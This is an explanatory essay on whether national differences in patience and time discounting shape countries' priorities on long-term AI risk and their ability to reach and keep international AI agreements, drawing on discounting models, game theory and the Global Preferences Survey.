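# Cultural variation in future orientation and prospects for global agreement on long-term AI risk

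## The question and the terms it uses

Future orientation is the cultural trait of planning for, investing in and caring about the future. Patience, the willingness to wait for a larger reward, is the part economists have measured best. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the Global Preferences Survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that the countries with the highest average patience were in Western Europe and the English-speaking world.

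Governments also differ in how they approach artificial intelligence (AI). They are partly concerned about long-run AI risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Much of their interest is in near-term benefit, meaning the growth, public services, military advantage or prestige that a country expects from AI within a few years.

A simple hypothesis connecting the two differences is that patient countries give more weight to long-run AI risk and impatient countries give more weight to near-term benefit. The two groups would then want different things from a global agreement, which should make one harder to reach.

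In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae argued that nations differ in patience, which he called the "effective desire of accumulation", and that this partly explains why some grow rich and others stay poor. He thought that care for one's descendants and habits of self-restraint strengthened this desire, and that dangerous living conditions and the pull of present pleasures weakened it. Few studies have directly tested whether the idea extends to AI, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects such as climate policy.

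### Patience and discounting

A person's discount rate is the yearly percentage by which she marks down a future benefit or loss against one today. If she finds 100 euros today and 110 euros in a year equally good, her rate is 10 per cent. If she prefers the 110 euros, her rate is lower and she is more patient. The discount factor expresses the same preference as the present value of one unit received one period later. At a discount rate r it equals 1/(1+r), which is about 0.91 when r is 10 per cent.

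Time preference is how much more a person or government values a benefit now than the same benefit later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) separates it from time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence. Someone who takes 100 euros now over a larger sum in a year may doubt that the payer will still be around, so she discounts the future without necessarily being impatient. Survey answers mix the two, and Frederick and colleagues suspect that many choices would imply much lower rates of time preference, possibly even zero, if researchers could remove the other reasons for discounting.

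In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of extinction risk, doubt about survival is itself a reason to consume early. Having children partly hedges against one's own death, but not against human extinction. People who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously could therefore look impatient in a survey, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, applies one constant discount rate, r, to every year. A benefit k years away then has the weight 1/(1+r)^k, which is called exponential discounting. Over long periods, modest differences in the rate produce large differences in present value. At 2 per cent, 100 euros due in fifty years are worth about 37 euros today, and at 10 per cent less than one euro. A constant rate also keeps choices consistent, since delaying both options by the same amount never changes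 which one a person prefers.

People often don't discount future rewards at a constant rate. Someone may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, yet prefer 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow. This extra preference for immediate rewards is called present bias, and it makes people's measured patience depend on the delay they are asked about. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted 20 dollars in a month, 50 in a year or 100 in ten years to give up 15 dollars now. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Most of the fall seems to happen at short delays. When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found that discount rates no longer fell as the horizon lengthened.

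Future orientation covers more than money, and its measures agree only partly. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede built a national score for long-term orientation from survey items on thrift and persistence, but also on doing favours for friends and pride in one's country. Across 56 countries, his score correlates at 0.44 with the patience that Falk and colleagues measured, and it places Eastern European and Asian countries considerably higher than their measure does. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) compared ten measures and found a common factor that explained about a third of the variation between countries. Yet in the GLOBE survey of national cultures, countries that scored higher on future-oriented practices tended to score somewhat lower on future-oriented values.

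### The rate a government uses

A social discount rate is the rate a government uses to weigh the future costs and benefits of public policy. It need not match its citizens' patience. The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, which Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, set out as

ρ = δ + ηg

Here ρ is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Only δ resembles impatience. A government that refuses to favour the living over the unborn sets δ at zero, but with growth of 2 per cent and η at 1 it still discounts at 2 per cent, because its future citizens will be richer. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern proposed a rate of 1.4 per cent for climate policy and defended it on ethical grounds, arguing that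 public policy should not prefer earlier generations simply because they come first.

The discount rate a government uses can change with the party in power. The official American estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was 42 dollars under President Obama, 7 dollars or less in Donald Trump's first term and 190 dollars under President Biden. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, attributes much of this variation to discount rates. Americans' patience is unlikely to have changed that much over the same years. A single government may also use several rates at once. According to IEMA, an environmental professional body, British Treasury guidance allows 3 per cent for projects of up to 75 years, 2.5 per cent for those of up to 125 years, and typically 1.5 per cent for health.

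### Four links from patience to agreement

Citizens' patience can affect a global agreement on AI only if four things are true. Patience about money must extend to catastrophic risk, that patience must shape public opinion on AI, public opinion must shape governments' positions, and those positions must determine whether agreements form.

The correlation between the ends of such a chain shrinks quickly as links are added. A correlation of 0.5 is strong for social data. If each of the four links were that strong, and patience affected agreement only through them, the correlation between patience and agreement in a simple linear model would be 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

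Psychologists disagree about whether people who are patient about money are also patient about other things. Odum, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Delay Discounting of Different Outcomes*, conclude that people who discount money steeply also discount other outcomes steeply. *How many impulsivities?* reports no correlation between the discounting of money and of health, and finds that discounting of delayed rewards is largely independent of discounting of uncertain ones. Frederick and colleagues cite weak correlations between the discounting of money and of health, and almost none between the discounting of gains and of losses. They also caution that a patient person may skip exercise because she doubts that it works. Similarly, a patient person who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible has no reason to pay to prevent one.

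The difference between gains and losses matters because the Global Preferences Survey uses questions about payments to be received, while a catastrophe is a loss. Gong and colleagues found in online samples that Chinese respondents discounted future gains more than Americans did, but not future losses, for both money and the environment. If that result is general, ranking countries by their patience over gains could mislead readers about how those countries treat future harm. Climate data and laboratory games about future losses offer a closer test, since both involve giving something up now to avoid damage later.

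Surveys of attitudes to AI bear on the second link. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what people in several countries want from AI regulation, found that people who see AI as riskier prefer safety over innovation, as do those who expect its effects to be unpredictable or to affect them personally. These are beliefs about AI, whereas patience is how much weight people give to future outcomes, so a country could be cautious about AI without being patient. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international over national rules, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference. Differences in patience would suggest a different pattern, because patience is high in the United States and low on average in South America. But wanting international rules is different from worrying about long-run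 risk, and the study covers too few countries to settle the matter.

National AI strategies and laws are the evidence to examine for the third link. A national AI strategy is a document that sets out a government's aims, spending and rules for AI. One can compare the risks listed in a strategy with what the country's public says it wants. The swings in the American carbon estimate are a warning that official priorities can change without a matching change in public patience.

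The record of climate negotiations and AI diplomacy provides evidence on the last link, from countries' priorities to agreement between them. Countries may fail to agree even when their priorities are similar, for instance because each fears that the other will cheat. They may also find a bargain despite different priorities if it gives each side what it values most.

### Country averages, individuals and income

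Much of the available evidence compares country averages, and a correlation between averages need not hold for the people within each country. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Robinson demonstrated this problem in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using data from the 1930 United States census. Among individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. Across the 48 states, the correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The signs differ because immigrants had mostly settled in states where literacy was high. Grouping also tends to enlarge correlations. When Robinson merged the states into nine regions, the correlation became −0.619.

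Robinson's formula, rearranged, connects the levels:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_e the correlation between group averages, and r_w the average correlation within groups. The squares η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of each variable's variation that lie between groups. (This η has nothing to do with the one in the Ramsey rule.)

Falk and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience, with the rest lying between people in the same country. If concern about AI varied in the same proportions, country averages of patience and concern correlated at 0.8, and the two were uncorrelated within each country, the correlation across all individuals would be 0.135 × 0.8, or about 0.11. Measurement error inflates the differences within countries, so the true share between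 countries is probably higher, though Falk and colleagues are confident that it does not exceed half.

It is also risky to infer how patient a government is from how patient its citizens are. Ministers answer to parties, companies, armed forces and allies, so a cabinet may be far more or less patient than the average voter. A correlation between citizens' average patience and government policy might still help predict policy, but it would not show that citizens' patience caused it.

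Income is the main rival explanation. Patience alone accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in log income per head across the 76 countries of the Global Preferences Survey. Patience may make countries rich through saving and schooling, but Rieger and colleagues point out that wealth may also produce patience, since people in rich and stable countries can rely more on the future. Income could also affect AI policy directly, because rich countries have more AI companies to protect and more officials to study distant risks.

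Rieger and colleagues show how much accounting for income can matter. They used petrol prices, which depend heavily on tax, as a rough measure of environmental policy. Their patience index added 0.18 to the share of variation explained when the other variable was the volatility of economic growth, but only 0.01 when it was income per head. For government credit ratings, the index added 0.05 beyond income and remained clearly significant. Patience is therefore not just a proxy for wealth, but a study that leaves income out will probably overstate how much patience explains.

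### Two meanings of "long-term"

People call a risk long-term because it is far off, or because its consequences last. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, used the first meaning when it asked whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The second meaning fits a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Extinction is permanent, and the statement gives no date for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the statement as a survey question.

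A harm may be permanent and still arrive soon. Its expected date can also change a lot while the nature of the harm stays the same. For example, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers expected human-level AI 13 to 48 years sooner than a similar group had fourteen months earlier.

Patience matters less when a loss is near, but it still matters. If a patient country discounts future losses at 2 per cent a year and an impatient one at 10 per cent, the impatient country gives a single loss thirty years away about a tenth of the weight that the patient one does. For a single loss three years away, the proportion is about four-fifths. But if the loss begins in three years and recurs every year for ever, the proportion is only about a sixth, because the impatient country discounts the later losses much more heavily.

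## Theory: how discounting affects a country's priorities and its bargaining

### Paying now to avoid a later loss

Suppose a government can spend 1 unit today to make a loss of 100 units in t years less likely. If the spending lowers the probability of the loss by Δp, it saves 100Δp units on average. At a discount rate r, that saving is worth 100Δp/(1+r)^t today. Spending the unit is therefore worthwhile if the cut in risk is at least

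Δp = (1+r)^t / 100

When a loss is three years away, a government with a discount rate of 1 per cent would approve a safety measure only if it cut the risk of the loss by at least 1.03 percentage points. A government with a rate of 5 per cent would require a cut of at least 1.16 points, so the two would approve nearly the same measures. When the loss is fifty years away, the minimum cuts are 1.6 and 11.5 points, so the more patient government would approve many measures that the other would reject.

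Surveys and experiments, such as Thaler's, often find much steeper discount rates. Rates of 10 and 50 per cent are not extreme by that standard, and they already produce a wide gap at three years. The table gives the smallest worthwhile cut in risk, in percentage points.

| Discount rate | Loss in 3 years | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.16 | 1.63 | 11.5 |
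| 10% | 1.33 | 2.59 | over 100 |
| 50% | 3.38 | 57.7 | over 100 |

Where the figure is over 100, the payment is never worthwhile, even if it removes the risk completely.

Governments probably do not discount as steeply as people do in surveys. A household may ask for 50 per cent more to wait for a payment because it is short of cash or doubts that the payer will keep the promise. A government that can borrow at a few per cent a year has neither reason. But a minister who expects to leave office in two years may care very little about what happens ten years from now.

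Recent forecasts put very capable AI a few years away. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They took it to imply that AI had sped up progress at the company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The same month, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent. Forbes Australia quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

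Only Christiano's forecast is about harm; the others are about what AI will be able to do, and a catastrophe could follow years later or never. But if governments accept dates like these, ordinary differences in patience will hardly change how they weigh a single loss. Differences in when they expect the loss will matter more. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a government that expects the loss in three years needs a cut in risk of 1.16 points, while an equally patient government that expects it in thirty years needs 4.3.

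Patience still matters if the loss recurs every year. If a catastrophe in three years would cause a loss of 5 units in every year after it, the smallest worthwhile cut in risk is 1.16 percentage points at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 0.21 at 1 per cent. Near dates for a catastrophe therefore weaken the hypothesis that patient countries worry more about AI, but do not refute it.

### Growth and the Ramsey rule

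Under the Ramsey rule, ρ = δ + ηg, a country may also discount heavily because its economy is growing fast (g). If two countries both have pure time preference δ of 1 per cent and η of 1, but one grows at 1.5 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent, their discount rates are 2.5 and 6 per cent. For a loss twenty years away, the slower-growing country needs a cut in risk of 1.6 points and the faster-growing one needs 3.2. Someone who saw only their policies might wrongly conclude that the faster-growing country had a less patient culture. Economists also disagree about the right values of δ and η, and this was a large part of the dispute between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy.

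The growth term applies to small losses of consumption, but it mostly disappears when the loss is people's lives. As people get richer, they will pay more to stay alive. In the standard economic model that *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) applies to AI, the amount they will pay for a year of life grows at roughly ηg when η is above 1. This cancels the growth term and leaves only pure time preference. A fast-growing country therefore has a reason to delay spending on protection against modest economic harm from AI, but that reason does not apply to extinction.

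### Trading growth against extinction

Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but has a yearly probability q of killing everyone. The answer depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly 250,000 dollars and consumption per person is around 40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

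q × v ≤ g

With g at 10 per cent, the rule implies that Americans should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 per cent. The discount rate does not affect this limit. Extinction removes all future years and faster growth improves all of them, so changing the discount rate scales the loss and the benefit equally.

The results depend heavily on η. If η is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has about a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If η is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people near it have little to gain from more consumption. At the same yearly risk, society should then stop after four and a half years, which makes people 57 per cent richer and carries a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk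 is 2 per cent, society should not run the AI at all, whether η is 1 or 2.

Jones points out that people in poor countries would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Under the formula, with η at 2, v is only 2.5 in a country with half of American consumption, so that country should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent. Two equally patient countries could therefore disagree about AI because one is poorer.

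Patience does matter in a second version of the model, in which society accepts a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for benefits that arrive over time, but the direction of its effect depends on what those benefits are. If AI makes consumption unlimited but does not help people live longer, then with η at 2 the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 per cent at Jones's baseline discount rate to 3.1 per cent at a lower one. The hypothesis predicts this, since a more patient society places more value on the future it could lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent as the discount rate falls, because longer lives are mostly a distant benefit, which a more patient society values more.

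The figure of 91 per cent comes partly from the assumption that births continue at the same rate, which makes the population grow faster for ever when deaths fall. Jones also works out a case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting of the future, in which society would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent to double life expectancy. Both cases treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk. The model also omits the possibility that waiting may make AI safer. Houlden's extension of it, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for pauses, and in the corrected version of its code some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

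In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, harms people now alive. He counts only the interests of existing people, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If successful AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

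These limits ignore time preference. With a constant yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and a rate of pure time preference δ, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (m₁ + δ)/(m₀ + δ)

In Bostrom's main case, the highest acceptable risk from AI falls from 97 per cent with no discounting to 69 per cent when the discount rate δ is 1 per cent, 44 per cent when it is 3 per cent and 19 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Discounting lowers the limit because the centuries of extra life are far away, while the danger comes at the launch. Patient people should therefore accept more risk from AI than impatient people, which is the reverse of the hypothesis.

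Bostrom's results on timing support the same conclusion, with one exception. When safety improves with time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and discounting lengthens it. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, an impatient person also dislikes waiting for that improvement, so discounting can favour an earlier launch. The statistician Olle Häggström argues that it would be abhorrent, under present circumstances, to accelerate in the way Bostrom defends. A government that also counted people not yet born would have more reason to wait, because the delay would be over before they were born, while extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom leaves that case for later work.

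*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that impatience has two opposing effects, since it reduces the weight of both future extinction and future growth. In their model, risk aversion matters much more. With a 3 per cent rate of time preference, risk aversion of 1.5 and AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year, a government acting for its citizens would accept a long-run extinction risk of at most about 0.009 per cent.

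Patience has a clearer effect on how much a country should spend to make AI safer, assuming somebody will build it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent, half of which spending can remove. If the danger comes in ten years, the best response is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year, even with no concern for future generations. The figure is this high because American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

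That calculation uses a yearly discount factor of 0.99. To compare a patient country directly with an impatient one, we can solve Jones's equation again with a factor of 0.90, keeping the value of life and every other input unchanged.

| Yearly discount factor | Danger in 5 years | Danger in 10 years | Danger in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 16.9% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP | 10.2% of GDP |
| 0.90 | 8.6% of GDP | 5.4% of GDP | nothing |

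The hypothesis holds here, especially for distant dangers. But if the danger is five years away, even the impatient country should spend a very large amount. The best amount also depends on the size of the risk and how well the spending works. In simulations that varied both, Jones found an average optimum of 8.1 per cent of GDP, but the optimum was zero in a third of cases. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the far future. If they are right, a government that spends almost nothing on AI safety probably does so because it doubts the risk or the remedies, rather than because its citizens are impatient.

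### Keeping an agreement

Even if two countries want to slow AI development, each may fear that the other will cheat. Economists usually model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Levinson (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*, gives a version that can be applied to two countries. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so in a single round both race and get 1.

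Repetition can change this. Write T for the payoff from racing alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing, and let d be the discount factor. Suppose each country restrains itself until the other cheats, and races for ever afterwards. Keeping the agreement is worth R + dR + d²R + …, or R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

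d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. A yearly discount rate of 5 per cent gives a factor of 0.95, and even 50 per cent gives 0.67. Only a rate above 100 per cent would give a factor below 0.5, so differences in patience of the size economists usually discuss would not prevent cooperation.

The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If racing alone were worth 41 instead of 5, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.95, and countries with discount rates much above 5 per cent could not cooperate. Patience therefore matters most when a country believes that a short period of cheating would bring an enormous gain.

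An agreement is also harder to keep if it may soon stop mattering. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that one country gains a decisive lead in AI, after which neither country receives any further payoff from the game. The effective discount factor is then

d = (1 − h)/(1 + r)

At a discount rate of 5 per cent and h of 0.5, the value is 0.476, which is below 0.5, so cooperation breaks down. Cooperation survives only if the chance of a lead is at most 47.5 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent, or 49.5 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent, so patience makes very little difference.

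Slow detection has a similar effect. If a country can cheat for k years before the other notices, it receives T in each of those years, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. The table shows how long cheating can go unnoticed before it becomes the better choice, with and without a risk that somebody gains a decisive lead.

| Discount rate | No risk of a decisive lead | 20% yearly risk of a decisive lead |
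|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 3.0 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

Two patient countries can tolerate poor monitoring for decades if their rivalry moves slowly. When a decisive lead may be close, any two countries, however patient, need to catch cheating within about three years.

It is unclear whether states could detect cheating on an AI agreement quickly. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is badly suited to traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are often the same. Inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct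 hardware or verifiable watermarks. Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues, however, that states can limit frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. The speed of detection matters more than small differences in discount rates, since an agreement that looks stable with yearly inspections may fail if cheating stays hidden for three years.

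### Agreeing on the terms

Patience helps countries keep an agreement but can make them slower to reach one, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Countries that care about the future have more to lose if the agreement collapses, so they are less tempted to cheat. But they also expect to live with the terms for a long time, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones.

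A simple example shows how strong this second effect can be. Two countries each earn 1 a year without an agreement. They can choose between two agreements, each of which gives 4 a year to one country and 2 to the other, and each country waits for the other to give in. Waiting costs a country 1 a year, since it could have had 2 by conceding. If the other side concedes, the country that waited gains an extra 2 a year for ever, which is worth 2/r. Waiting and conceding are equally attractive when the other side's chance of conceding is r/2 a year. Since either side may give in, the average wait is 1/r years: ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent, twenty at 5 per cent and a hundred at 1 per cent. (The game also has equilibria in which one side gives in at once, for instance because it knows that the other never will.)

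The risk that somebody gains a decisive lead shortens countries' wait for better terms, because it leaves less time to enjoy them. If that risk is 20 per cent a year, the average wait falls to about 4 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 4.8 years at 1 per cent. The risk therefore makes countries more likely to agree a deal early, but also more likely to break it.

Unequal patience affects who gets the better terms. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two sides who take turns to propose how to divide a fixed gain, where each refusal costs time. If each side knows how patient the other is, they agree at once, and the more patient side usually gets the larger share. When offers follow each other quickly, a side with discount rate r₁ facing one with rate r₂ gets about

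r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

If the two sides have discount rates of 1 and 5 per cent, the more patient side gets about 83 per cent of the gain. A 20 per cent yearly risk that the opportunity disappears adds about 20 percentage points to both rates, and the patient side's share falls to 54 per cent. In this model, the two sides can still reach an agreement when their patience differs, but the impatient side accepts worse terms because it loses more by waiting.

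In Rubinstein's model, the two sides can divide the gain in any proportion, but that may be impossible when countries are bargaining over who leads in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept limits on the pace of AI development that leave it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. Such a threat makes holding out more expensive for China, but it does not make second place more acceptable. A country that fears permanent weakness may refuse a deal regardless of its discount rate.

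Differences in patience can make an agreement more valuable. Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (1999) that two sides can both gain if the less patient one takes more of the benefits early and the more patient one takes more later. Suppose an agreement creates 2 units a year indefinitely, which two countries could split equally. If a country with a 5 per cent discount rate takes everything for the first fifteen years and a country with a 1 per cent rate takes everything after that, the present value of the first country's share rises from 21 to 21.8 units, and that of the second country's share from 101 to 174. In AI policy, an impatient country might accept strict limits later in return for money, computing power or access to technology now.

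The impatient country has no reason to keep this bargain once its fifteen years are over. Lehrer and Pauzner recognised this problem and found that self-enforcing agreements cannot achieve all the possible gains from trade over time. The trade also depends on the game being likely to last. If the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, the impatient country would want everything for at least three years, and the patient country would then do slightly worse than under an equal split.

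### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

Writing for Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. With Levinson's payoffs, this is false in a single round. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. The claim can be true if the game repeats, the countries detect cheating quickly, and a decisive lead is not too likely. It can also be true if racing is dangerous enough for the country that races.

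Suppose that any race has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 95 units, whichever of them is responsible. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average (0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 95), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to be the first to break an agreement, even in a single round.

Mutual racing can still persist, because holding back does not remove the danger if the other country is already racing. A country that holds back then gets −2.85 on average, compared with −1.88 if it joins the race. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the American and Chinese position to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. Cooperation is the better outcome, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after the rabbit. In the AI example, a country should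 hold back if it thinks the other is at least 49 per cent likely to do the same.

Each country's confidence that the other is constrained therefore matters more than its patience. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if both sides have enough of this confidence, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide it without trust. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the other country did only if a second racer added enough danger. In the example, raising the chance of catastrophe from 3 to 5 per cent would be enough, since joining the race would then be worth −3.80.

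Patience affects which game the countries are playing. A country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone only if the present value of the loss from catastrophe is more than about 62 units. If the loss of 95 comes three years after the race, it is worth 82 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 71 at 10 per cent, so restraint remains stable. At 50 per cent it is worth only 28, and the country faces a prisoner's dilemma. A country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent instead of 3 also faces a prisoner's dilemma, even if it does not discount the loss.

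The value of winning is also in dispute. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both countries will race despite the danger, because they share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets supremacy. Whether that is rational depends on the size of the prize. Suppose an agreement gives each country 3 a year and prevents either from gaining a decisive lead. If it collapses, there is a 50 per cent chance each year that one country gains the lead and receives a fixed prize every year afterwards, while the loser gets nothing. With equal chances of winning, a country with a discount rate of 5 per cent should break the agreement only if the prize is worth more than about 6.2 a year, about twice what the agreement gives it. The threshold is 6.0 at a discount rate of 1 per cent and 6.3 at 10 per cent. Patience has almost no effect because a more patient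 country places a higher value on both a lasting agreement and a lasting victory.

A country that is well ahead has a better chance of winning, so it needs a smaller prize to make racing worthwhile. This supports the argument, made in the law and national security publication Lawfare, that a truce makes more sense the closer a race is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also doubts that the prize would be as large as many people think. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack, so even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. If they think, even wrongly, that a rival is close to escaping nuclear deterrence, they may attack first.

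## Surveys and experiments that measure patience across countries

Testing whether patient countries treat AI risk differently requires a measure of each country's patience. Economists usually ask people to choose between money now and more money later, while psychologists and sociologists more often ask about habits and values. The two approaches can rank the same countries quite differently, and neither directly measures concern about catastrophes.

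### How the Global Preferences Survey works

The polling company Gallup ran the Global Preferences Survey in 2012 as part of its annual World Poll. It interviewed a representative sample, usually of about 1,000 people, in each of 76 countries, which together had about 90 per cent of the world's population and income. Two questions measured patience.

The first is a series of five choices, which economists call a staircase. The respondent imagines choosing between 100 euros today and 154 euros in 12 months. If she would wait, the interviewer lowers the later payment to 125 euros. If she would take the money today, the interviewer raises it to 185. Each further choice narrows the range, and the five answers sort people into 32 groups. For example, someone with a discount rate of 30 per cent would wait for 154 euros, but not for 125. She would then wait for 139 and for 132, but not for 129,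 which puts her rate between 29 and 32 per cent.

The most patient group would wait a year for 103 euros, and the least patient would not wait even for 215. The staircase therefore covers discount rates from about 3 to 115 per cent, and half of its 32 groups are for people with rates above 54 per cent. It separates impatient people well but hardly distinguishes between the rates that governments use. Someone with a rate of 1 per cent falls into the most patient group and someone with a rate of 5 per cent into the next, although that difference has a large effect on how much a government should spend to prevent a loss fifty years away.

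Falk and colleagues converted the sums into local currencies so that they were about the same share of median household income everywhere. They also told respondents to assume there would be no inflation. They added this instruction after some people in pilot interviews in 22 countries said they would always take the money today because they could not tell how prices would change. It is hard to know how many respondents in high-inflation countries managed to follow the instruction.

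For the second question, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to give up something beneficial today in order to benefit more in the future. To choose the questions and decide how much each should count, Falk and colleagues tested 409 German undergraduates, who answered many possible survey questions and also made choices with real money. The combination that best predicted the paid choices was

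patience = 0.71 × staircase + 0.29 × self-rating

Both answers enter the formula as standard deviations from the world average. Falk and colleagues then rescaled the result so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among all respondents. A country's score therefore shows how patient its people are relative to everyone else in the survey, and it can't be converted into a discount rate.

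A few countries' scores need extra caution. In Vietnam, interviewers offered the wrong amount at one step, so Falk and colleagues had to give 676 of the 1,000 respondents the same staircase result. In Iran, all the sums were ten times too large, an error they could not correct. The sample for the United Arab Emirates left out non-Arabs, who made up more than half of the adults living there.

### Which countries are most patient

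The regional averages from Falk and colleagues are highest in the rich English-speaking countries outside Europe and lowest in Latin America.

| Region | Number of countries | Average patience |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | 0.73 |
| Western Europe | 11 | 0.49 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | 0.00 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 9 | −0.14 |
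| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | −0.16 |
| South America (with Central America and the Caribbean) | 13 | −0.21 |

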